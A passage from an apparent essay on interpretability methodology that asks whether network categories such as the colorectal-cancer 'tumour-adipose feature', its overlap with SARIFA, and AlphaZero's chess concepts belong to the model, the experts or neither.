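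A test that starts from human domains can confirm or reject the links on its list, but it can't reveal that a model groups words in some other way. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds hierarchies upwards from activations, and one of its examples merges features with different meanings but related syntax. A researcher who began with animals, vehicles and sports would not have looked for that group. The example comes from layer 0 and was selected from a larger set, so it doesn't show how common such groups are.

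### Whether the structure survives a change of task

All these tests assume that the model has one structure to find. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this assumption with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks to estimate how similar the 30 concepts were: listing and checking features, choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The human data for the feature task came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, and Americans did the other two tasks in English.

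Suresh and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in distances from one task was explained by the distances from another. A value of 1 would mean that the two tasks gave the same arrangement.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and three-word choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and pair ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Three-word choices and pair ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

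People's answers were more consistent than GPT-3's, despite the differences in language and country. But GPT-3's feature lists and three-word choices agreed with each other as well as people's answers did on the least consistent pair of tasks. Much of GPT-3's inconsistency came from its pair ratings, which also matched human judgements worst. So GPT-3 may have had a fairly stable structure that it expressed badly on a numerical scale. The human results were averages over groups, so they don't show how consistent any one person would be across the three tasks.

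The test was narrow, with only thirty concepts from two very different domains, and GPT-3 is now an old model. Asking models to reason step by step made only some of them more consistent, and none as consistent as people. There seems to be no direct replication with newer models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still relied on the 2023 study when it described language models as varying with the task.

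*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of stability within a single task. Language models read a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and supplied the word. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B between 1 and 120 worked examples and measured the similarities between concepts in its internal activations. The similarities with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those with 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. This suggests that the structure settles once the model has enough examples, but the task stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether the structure is stable across different tasks.

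Changing a prompt's wording can also move concepts in different ways. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared a neutral prompt with prompts about a word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge. No single direction explained more than about 15 percent of the variation in how the words' activations moved. Concrete words moved in somewhat more uniform directions than abstract ones, which may make a hierarchy of animals or tools more stable than one of abstract ideas. The paper's main finding, that different models move concepts in similar ways, doesn't show that any one model keeps the same hierarchy under every prompt.

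If the structure varies with the task, an investigator describing "the model's hierarchy" has to state the task, prompt and range of inputs for which the links hold, and the layer if the evidence comes from activations. The investigator can test each proposed link with at least two tasks and record where it holds. In the study by Suresh and colleagues, most of the methods separated tools from reptiles, but groupings within those domains varied more. An investigator who saw that pattern could report the broad division as stable and list the narrower groupings by task. An image classifier with one fixed set of labels has less room to vary by task, though its links can still change from layer to layer.

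## Deciding whether an odd category belongs to the model, the expert or neither

An expert shown a group of inputs may be unable to name it, or may offer a name that fits only some of the inputs. The model may have a category that people lack, or the expert may be forcing one of their own categories onto the group. The group may also be noise, or an artifact of how the investigator collected or clustered the inputs.

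Noise and accidents of method produce faults in the group itself, but projection can make the description wrong even when the group is sound. A pathologist can misname a stable category in a network, as "carcinoma" would misname group 2 of the prostate network. The investigator should therefore test the group before anyone names it, and then test the name.

### Testing the group, then the name

To check for noise, the investigator can cluster two random halves of the inputs separately, then use each clustering to sort the same 10,000 fresh inputs. Suppose each clustering puts 100 of them into its version of the puzzling group. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about one input, since 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1. If the two versions share 60 inputs, the group is not noise, but it probably is noise if the closest match in the other clustering shares only three or four.

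A recurring group may still come from the method, because a clustering algorithm can make the same mistake every time. The investigator should therefore vary the number of clusters, the source of the inputs and the measure of similarity. The model should also respond similarly to new members of the group in some way that wasn't used to form it. For example, if the group came from activations in one layer, the investigator can check the model's outputs. A group that has no effect on the outputs may still be a category of that layer, but the investigator shouldn't claim more than that.

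| Verdict | Result that marks it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The group doesn't recur when the investigator repeats the clustering | Drop the group and report how many were dropped |
| Product of the sampling | The group, or the theme that seemed to unite it, appears in inputs from only one source | Limit the claim to that source |
| Product of the method | The group depends on one number of clusters or one measure of similarity, and the model doesn't treat new members alike | Report it as a fact about the method |
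| Model's category with a projected description | The model treats new members alike, but the description predicts them only where the expert's own classification agrees with the model | Keep the group and discard the name |
| Model's category, correctly described | The description also works on disagreement items, and changing the described property changes the model's response | Keep both |
| Alien category | The model treats new members alike, and no existing human concept has the same members | Give the group a new name and keep testing |

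An investigator who can't run these tests should record the group as undecided. Much projection probably enters reports here, because investigators see "undecided" as a failure and prefer a label that looks like a result, such as "carcinoma".

An alien category can still be easy to describe. If further words confirmed the gap in the language-model feature for words beginning with "sta", its category would be "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'", which is easy to understand even though nobody had a use for it before. Useless categories count too. A network that separates pets from wild animals by traces of the camera has a category of its own, even though it will fail on zoo photographs taken with a phone.

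### Terms and distinctions

Two parties can use the same word for different categories, or different words for the same category. Brian Gaines and Mildred Shaw (1989) proposed a four-way comparison for experts who classify the same subject, which separates the terms the experts use from the distinctions they draw.

| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Same term | Consensus | Conflict |
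| Different terms | Correspondence | Contrast |

A classifier that outputs labels can take the place of one of the experts. The waterbird network and an ornithologist are in conflict because they both use the word "waterbird" but disagree about whether a sparrow beside a lake is one. Someone who compared only their vocabularies would report consensus.

Groups that come from activations have numbers instead of terms, so the comparison can show only whether the expert has a matching distinction. If a pathologist names group 2 "carcinoma", the shared term is not evidence that the network and the pathologist agree, because the pathologist supplied it for both. The investigator has to compare the tiles in the group with those the pathologist would call carcinoma.

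When the distinctions differ, it helps to find out how. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) considers a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". One person may think of cartoons and bright colours, and another of bold shapes and less text. The paper's framework separates differences in the attributes people consider, the values they prefer, the relations between attributes, the constraints they impose and the priority they give to each. The paper develops this framework through discussion and examples, not experiments, to describe how people and AI systems interpret a request, but it is also useful for comparing two categories. Two definitions may mention the same objects and differ only in how those objects must be related, which was the main difference in a well-documented case from cancer research.

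### The tumour-adipose feature

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate patients' risk of dying from colorectal cancer, using scanned slides of their tumours. They did not tell it which tissue features to look for. They then tested it on two further sets of 1,239 and 738 patients. The AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in one set and 0.69 in the other, which is clearly better than guessing but far from perfect.

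The team wanted to know what the network's risk scores depended on. Standard clinical features, such as tumour stage and grade and the patient's age, explained only 18 percent of the variance in the scores in each set, so the team looked for features in the tissue itself. They used a separate network, which other researchers had trained to identify similar everyday photographs, to turn 100,000 patches of tissue into lists of numbers. A clustering algorithm then used these lists to sort the patches into 200 groups.

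The share of each patient's tumour that fell into each group explained 73 percent of the variance in one set of patients and 80 percent in the other. It isn't surprising that 200 features explain more variance than a handful would, even though the team's measure adjusted for the number of features. Ten selected groups alone explained 57 and 61 percent, which is more convincing.

Pathologists then looked at the patches nearest the centre of each of these ten groups. In group 72 they saw small clusters of tumour cells next to a substantial amount of fat, or adipose tissue. Wulczyn and colleagues named this the *tumour-adipose feature*, or TAF. The survival network gave patches in this group an average risk score of 2.76, while the next-highest group averaged 0.97. Pathologists had also marked several features already known to be dangerous. The highest average among those was 1.03, for tumour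 cells that had invaded blood or lymph vessels.

TAF isn't just another name for the tumour's T category, which is how pathologists already record how deep it has grown. Depth could explain TAF, because a tumour that passes through the bowel wall reaches fat. But among tumours in category T3, the amount of TAF varied and was still associated with survival.

Group 122, another of the ten, shows why the table needs rows for sampling and method. The pathologists described it as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour. The survival network gave its patches a low average risk score, −0.86. In a regression with the other nine groups, a larger share of the tumour in this group clearly predicted a lower risk score in the first set of patients but had no clear association with it in the second. The similarity network may have formed the group because blurred pictures look alike. The survival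 network may respond to the blur, to the low-grade tumour or to both. Blurring some sharp patches and rerunning the survival network would help show which.

### What people learned from the examples

Five of the study's own researchers, two pathologists and three non-pathologists, then tried to learn TAF. They studied 50 example patches, practised on 50 more and saw the clustering algorithm's answers. They then sorted 200 new patches, half of them TAF according to the algorithm. The non-pathologists got 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 percent right, and the pathologists got 87.0 and 90.5 percent.

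These scores are high, and the examples included 25 random members of the group as well as the 25 most typical ones. But "right" here means that a person agreed with the clustering algorithm. The marking did not depend on how the survival network responded to the 200 patches.

The two pathologists made many of the same mistakes. One made 26 and the other 19, but they agreed on 93.5 percent of the patches and disagreed on only 13, so they must have shared 16 mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared two or three.

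Some patches may have been unclear, but one non-pathologist made only nine mistakes in all, so that person must have sorted at least seven of the 16 patches correctly. The pathologists may have shared an idea of "tumour next to fat" that differed slightly from the algorithm's group. This would be a mild case of projection, hidden by their 93.5 percent agreement. The individual answers would show whether the shared mistakes had something in common, such as a band of scar-like tissue between the tumour and the fat.

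In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists look for TAF using ordinary pathology methods. The pathologists, who had eight and twelve years of gastrointestinal experience, studied the example patches and then examined glass slides from 258 patients under a microscope. They scored TAF in each case as absent, in one place, in several places or widespread. They found it in 120 cases, including 63 where it was widespread.

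Before discussing their differences, they had given the same score in 72 percent of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90 percent, which gave a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because most cases did not have widespread TAF, two people scoring at random, in about the same proportions as they did, would have agreed on roughly two thirds of them.

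After adjustment for stage, patients with widespread TAF were dying at almost twice the rate of patients without TAF at any given time (hazard ratio 1.87 for death from any cause). Patients with TAF in only one or several places had no clear extra risk.

So two pathologists could learn the feature, agree on it fairly well and use it to predict survival. But kappa measures how well the pathologists agree with each other, and the hazard ratio relates their scores to patients' deaths, so neither compares the pathologists with the survival network.

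### A category that pathologists found for themselves

Other pathologists had meanwhile defined a very similar feature, SARIFA (Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas), without using a network. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or reactive connective tissue between them.

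Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker in colorectal cancer*, 2024) compared the two features by looking for SARIFA in each patch that Wulczyn and colleagues had published.

| Patches | Number showing SARIFA |
|---|---|
| Most typical TAF patches | 25 of 25 |
| Random TAF patches from the learning material | 16 of 25 |
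| TAF patches from the practice round | 13 of 25 |
| TAF patches from the final test | 63 of 100 |
| All TAF patches | 117 of 175 |
| Patches outside TAF | 0 of 125 |

TAF and SARIFA are different distinctions, but only the patches beyond the most typical ones show this. Anyone who had seen only the most typical patches would have concluded that they were one category under two names, which Gaines and Shaw would call correspondence. The total of 117 out of 175, or 67 percent, is somewhat too favourable because it includes the 25 patches that the team chose for being typical. Among the other 150, the share is 61 percent (95 percent Wilson interval 53 to 69 percent).

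Reitsam and colleagues also looked at why the remaining patches did not show SARIFA. Often, connective tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In some mucus-producing tumours, only the mucus touched the fat. In other patches, inflammatory cells or small clusters of nerve cells in the fat only looked like cancer. Most of the difference between TAF and SARIFA is in what Subramonyam and colleagues call a relation. Both features involve tumour cells and fat cells, but TAF requires them to be near each other and SARIFA requires them to touch. The nerve cells are a different kind of mismatch, because those patches need not show tumour cells near fat. The description "tumour next to fat" is therefore wrong for a small part of the patches it was meant to describe.

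The bottom row is weak evidence that every SARIFA patch is also a TAF patch, which would make SARIFA a narrower category inside TAF, a hierarchy link. With no cases among 125 patches, the true rate of SARIFA outside TAF could still be as high as 2.4 percent. TAF is one of 200 groups, and if the groups were equal in size it would contain 0.5 percent of all patches. SARIFA patches inside TAF would then make up about 0.3 percent of all patches, and up to eight times as many could lie outside it. To establish the link, an investigator should collect SARIFA patches first and count how many fall in group 72.

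### The part of TAF that is not SARIFA

Reitsam and colleagues also looked at whether TAF matters when the tumour doesn't touch the fat. They examined 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from a public collection and found TAF in 45. Overall survival tended to be slightly shorter in patients with TAF, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). They take this as a possible sign that direct contact drives most of the difference in survival.

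The comparison was too small to show that the rest of TAF is harmless. By a standard formula, the number of deaths that a study needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a hazard ratio HR is about

7.85 / (p(1 − p)(ln HR)²)

where p is the share of patients with the feature, here 45/138. For a benchmark, one can use the effect of SARIFA itself. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled the results of five groups of patients and obtained a hazard ratio of 1.53 for death from any cause. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 197 deaths, and there were only 138 patients. Even if TAF without contact were as dangerous as SARIFA, this comparison would probably have missed it.

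The right test of the survival network is whether it gives high risk scores to TAF patches without contact, so survival is the wrong test here too. The published figures suggest that it often does. Three quarters of the patches in group 72 scored above 1.66, compared with fewer than a quarter in the next-highest group. If 61 percent of group 72 shows SARIFA, and all of those patches scored above 1.66, then another 14 percent of the group scored that high without SARIFA. That is about a third of the patches without SARIFA, or about a fifth if the true share of SARIFA is at the top of its interval. This calculation is rough, but it gives a minimum, and running the network on patches with and without SARIFA would give the actual figure.

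Replacing "TAF" with "SARIFA" in a description of this network would therefore be a mistake. Reitsam and colleagues suggest using SARIFA to refine TAF, so that it focuses on what is most important biologically. That may well produce a better test for patients, but the refined category would be partly the pathologists' own, and the patches they removed would be the ones where the network's category differs from theirs.

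### Whose category TAF is

TAF is not noise, since people could recognise it in new patches and the survival network gave patches in group 72 unusually high scores. It also doesn't seem to be a product of one hospital's slides, because the survival network came from Graz in Austria and L'Imperio and colleagues found the feature in patients from Monza in Italy.

But TAF may not be the survival network's category. The boundary of group 72 came from the clustering algorithm and the other network, which had learned to compare everyday photographs. The survival network influenced the boundary only indirectly. Wulczyn and colleagues tried eight numbers of clusters, from 10 to 500, and chose 200 because the best ten groups then predicted the survival network's scores most accurately. They did not test which patches the survival network itself treats alike. It might have a broader category that includes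 TAF, several narrower ones, or a response that varies smoothly with the amount of fat and has no boundary.

The high share of variance explained doesn't settle this either. Many ways of dividing tissue into 200 groups might predict the scores about as well, because any fine enough division will partly separate dangerous tissue from harmless tissue. Groups from an untrained network would be a useful control. If they also explained 70 percent of the variance, we would learn little about these particular groups from the 73 and 80 percent figures.

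The link with survival also doesn't show that the pathologists in Monza were scoring the network's category. The clearest counterexample is SARIFA, which pathologists defined without the survival network and which, in the pooled results, predicts both deaths from the cancer and deaths from any cause. If two categories both predict survival, that can't show which one a network uses. The pathologists could have learned "tumour near fat", "tumour touching fat" or "ragged tumour edge" from the example patches and obtained a similar hazard ratio with any of them.

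In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison, between pathologists' findings and the risk scores of another network, which their team had trained earlier to predict survival. SARIFA-positive tumours had 8.44 times the odds of a high-risk score, after adjustment for depth and lymph node spread. This is evidence about the network, because the comparison uses its outputs. But SARIFA, depth and lymph node spread together explained only 29.6 percent of the variance in the scores, so the network responds mostly to other features.

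Tumours with TAF also had higher scores in that study. But the researchers counted every SARIFA-positive tumour as having TAF, so the difference might come entirely from those tumours. A comparison between tumours with TAF but no contact and tumours with neither would distinguish the two descriptions.

A better test would have pathologists measure the gap between the tumour and the nearest fat cell in several hundred patches, then compare those gaps with the original survival network's risk scores. If the score drops as soon as anything separates the tumour from the fat, the network's category is close to SARIFA. A gradual decline with distance would favour "tumour near fat", and no decline would suggest that the network responds to the fat itself. Until someone does this, TAF is best described as a category of the similarity network and the clustering algorithm, to which the survival network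 responds strongly.

### Concept proxies

TAF turned out to closely resemble a human category, but philosophers and AI researchers have also considered categories with no close human counterpart. Davidson's argument allows such categories, because it rules out only a conceptual scheme that differs from ours everywhere.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, asks whether a network's internal categories count as concepts. He adopts a modest account, on which even some animals have concepts. Alex the parrot, for example, could say in what respect, such as colour or shape, two unfamiliar objects were the same or different. On this account, having the concept of a colour requires at least one contrasting colour, as well as two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours.

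Boge doubts that networks meet even this standard. A person can keep connecting a concept to new ones, like a student who starts with only a vague idea of epigenetics. A network trained to minimise one measure of error may lack such connections, or have meaningless ones. He therefore prefers the term *functional concept proxy*. Something in a network is a proxy relative to a set of tasks if it does everything a concept would do for a person in those tasks, but fails to in at least one task outside the set.

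The waterbird network illustrates the definition. On ordinary photographs, whatever produces its label works roughly like the concept "waterbird". On photographs with reversed backgrounds it doesn't, which shows that it was only a proxy. An investigator can therefore test a category by looking for tasks where it stops working. Someone who thinks a survival network has a category for "tumour near fat" could test that category on stomach tumours, or on fat from another part of the body. If the category fails there, it has a limited range, but it may still be the network's own.

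The second half of Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Researchers speak of a "Clever Hans" problem when a network succeeds through a feature that won't help it elsewhere, such as the water behind a duck. Boge describes the opposite problem, in which a network succeeds through a feature that does generalise but for which nobody has a concept. Scientists can then predict more than they understand, and they can't get an explanation of the feature from the network. Boge opens with a comment about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

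Testing the network on slides from another hospital can show whether a strange feature is a local accident, which an expert can't tell from the pictures. The feature probably is one if accuracy drops sharply on the new slides, but it may be worth the expert's effort to learn if accuracy holds up.

Boge's definition of a proxy is deliberately permissive. When a reviewer asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person", he answered that it presumably does, because its designers built it that way. He also holds that one can attribute a proxy to a network without finding an interpretable part inside it, as long as the network's performance gives a reason to suppose there is one. The term is therefore suitable for describing what kind of thing an odd category is, but it doesn't help decide where the category's boundary runs or whether an expert has described it correctly.

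### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving such categories new names. They argue that a new word reminds researchers that the category may not be a human one, makes the category easy to discuss, and can be combined with other words. A successful word also has to be at a useful level of generality. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, and a word like "thing" is too general because it applies to everything.

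One objection is that people can describe anything in existing words if they use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with. Without the word "house", nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse". That seems a good reason to coin a word for a category that people will discuss often, but it only shows that the word is convenient, not that existing words can't describe the category.

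The researchers tested the idea by adding new words to a language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained embeddings for the new words on preference data, which record which of several answers is preferred, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Any change in the model's answers therefore had to come from the new word in the prompt. One word let them control the length of the answers, and another made repeated answers more varied.

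Both of those words express human concepts that the researchers wanted to teach the model. They show that a new word can carry a concept from people to a machine, but someone questioning an expert needs concepts to go the other way. A third word was meant to express the model's own notion of a good answer. People could put it in a prompt and read the results to learn what sort of answer the model rates highly.

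The third word is the most relevant one, but someone still has to read the answers and say what they have in common. A reader who expects good answers to be clear and accurate may find clarity and accuracy in them, while the model's ratings depend on length or a confident tone. The new word keeps the category separate from the human word "good", but people can still describe the category wrongly. To check their description, they would need a test, such as asking readers to predict which of two new answers the model will prefer.

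The later experiment in which a model offered "lack" as a synonym for an invented word included a check of this kind. Its strength is that it used the model's behaviour to determine whether the synonym was correct. But people had chosen the underlying concept, so although the experiment shows how to test a strange word, it doesn't show that anyone has recovered a strange concept.

The name TAF fits some of this advice. It was new, so researchers could discuss the group before they knew how it related to SARIFA. But "tumour-adipose feature" is also a description, and it suggests that every member shows tumour and fat. A neutral label such as "Group 72" would have been less memorable but also less misleading. A cautious investigator can use one until the description has passed a test on random members of the group.

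In the 2026 pooled analysis, Reitsam and colleagues propose renaming SARIFA too, as "tumour–adipocyte contact", because this describes it more clearly. The definition stays the same, so the old and new terms are a clear example of correspondence.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a model has a concept that people lack, one way to find out about it is to try to learn it. Schut and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Schut's team developed one method for finding concepts in AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and another for teaching them. The four players they taught had each won a world championship title in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess, and Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching succeeded.

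Earlier research looked in chess programs for concepts that players already use, such as the safety of the king. Searching for unfamiliar concepts avoids this bias toward what players already know. It also requires exceptional players as pupils, because a concept that is new to a club player may be routine for a world champion.

Still, four pupils is a small sample. Suppose success means that a player chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lessons. If practice and luck alone made each player equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Practice probably makes improvement more likely than that, so a comparison group is important. It could be equally strong players who study the same number of AlphaZero's games, chosen without regard to concept.

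Even if a grandmaster reliably gets better at guessing AlphaZero's moves, the reason might only be that the lessons taught them that AlphaZero often gives up pieces for a better position. Hewitt and colleagues mention a statement of this kind as an example of something nice to know but too general to be of much use. To rule out this explanation, the test should include positions where the general rule and the specific concept recommend different moves. These positions would serve the same purpose as disagreement items.

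The TAF experiment shows more clearly that when teaching succeeds, the pupils have learned whatever category the answer key contains. The teaching worked by any ordinary standard, but the five people learned the clustering algorithm's group because the algorithm had chosen the examples and marked the answers.

What the pupils' success shows depends on where the answer key comes from. If they have to match AlphaZero's moves in new positions, success is evidence about AlphaZero, and it meets the standard of matching a model's outputs over a stated range. It doesn't show that the pupils choose those moves for the same reason as AlphaZero. Several different ideas can lead to the same move, and AlphaZero may find it only by calculating many particular continuations, without any general idea.

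The same caution applies to the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert observers, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a concept unknown to people may explain it. That is possible, but better performance alone is not evidence of different categories, because a player who used only familiar concepts and calculated further than anyone else would also make surprising moves.

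To better understand why AlphaZero chooses its moves, an investigator could ask the pupils to write down what they learned, then have a second group of players predict AlphaZero's moves using only that explanation. The investigator could also suppress the internal activity that the researchers identified with the concept. If the explanation is right, AlphaZero's play should change mainly in positions where the pupils expect the concept to matter. As a control, the investigator could make an equally large change to other internal activity.

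An investigator would learn less from failing to teach a concept. The concept may not exist, but the examples may also have been poor, or the pupils may not have been ready for it. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that, with help, people can learn only what lies just beyond what they can already do alone. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that were both new and teachable, so a concept too strange to teach would not have reached the grandmasters. Their results therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.
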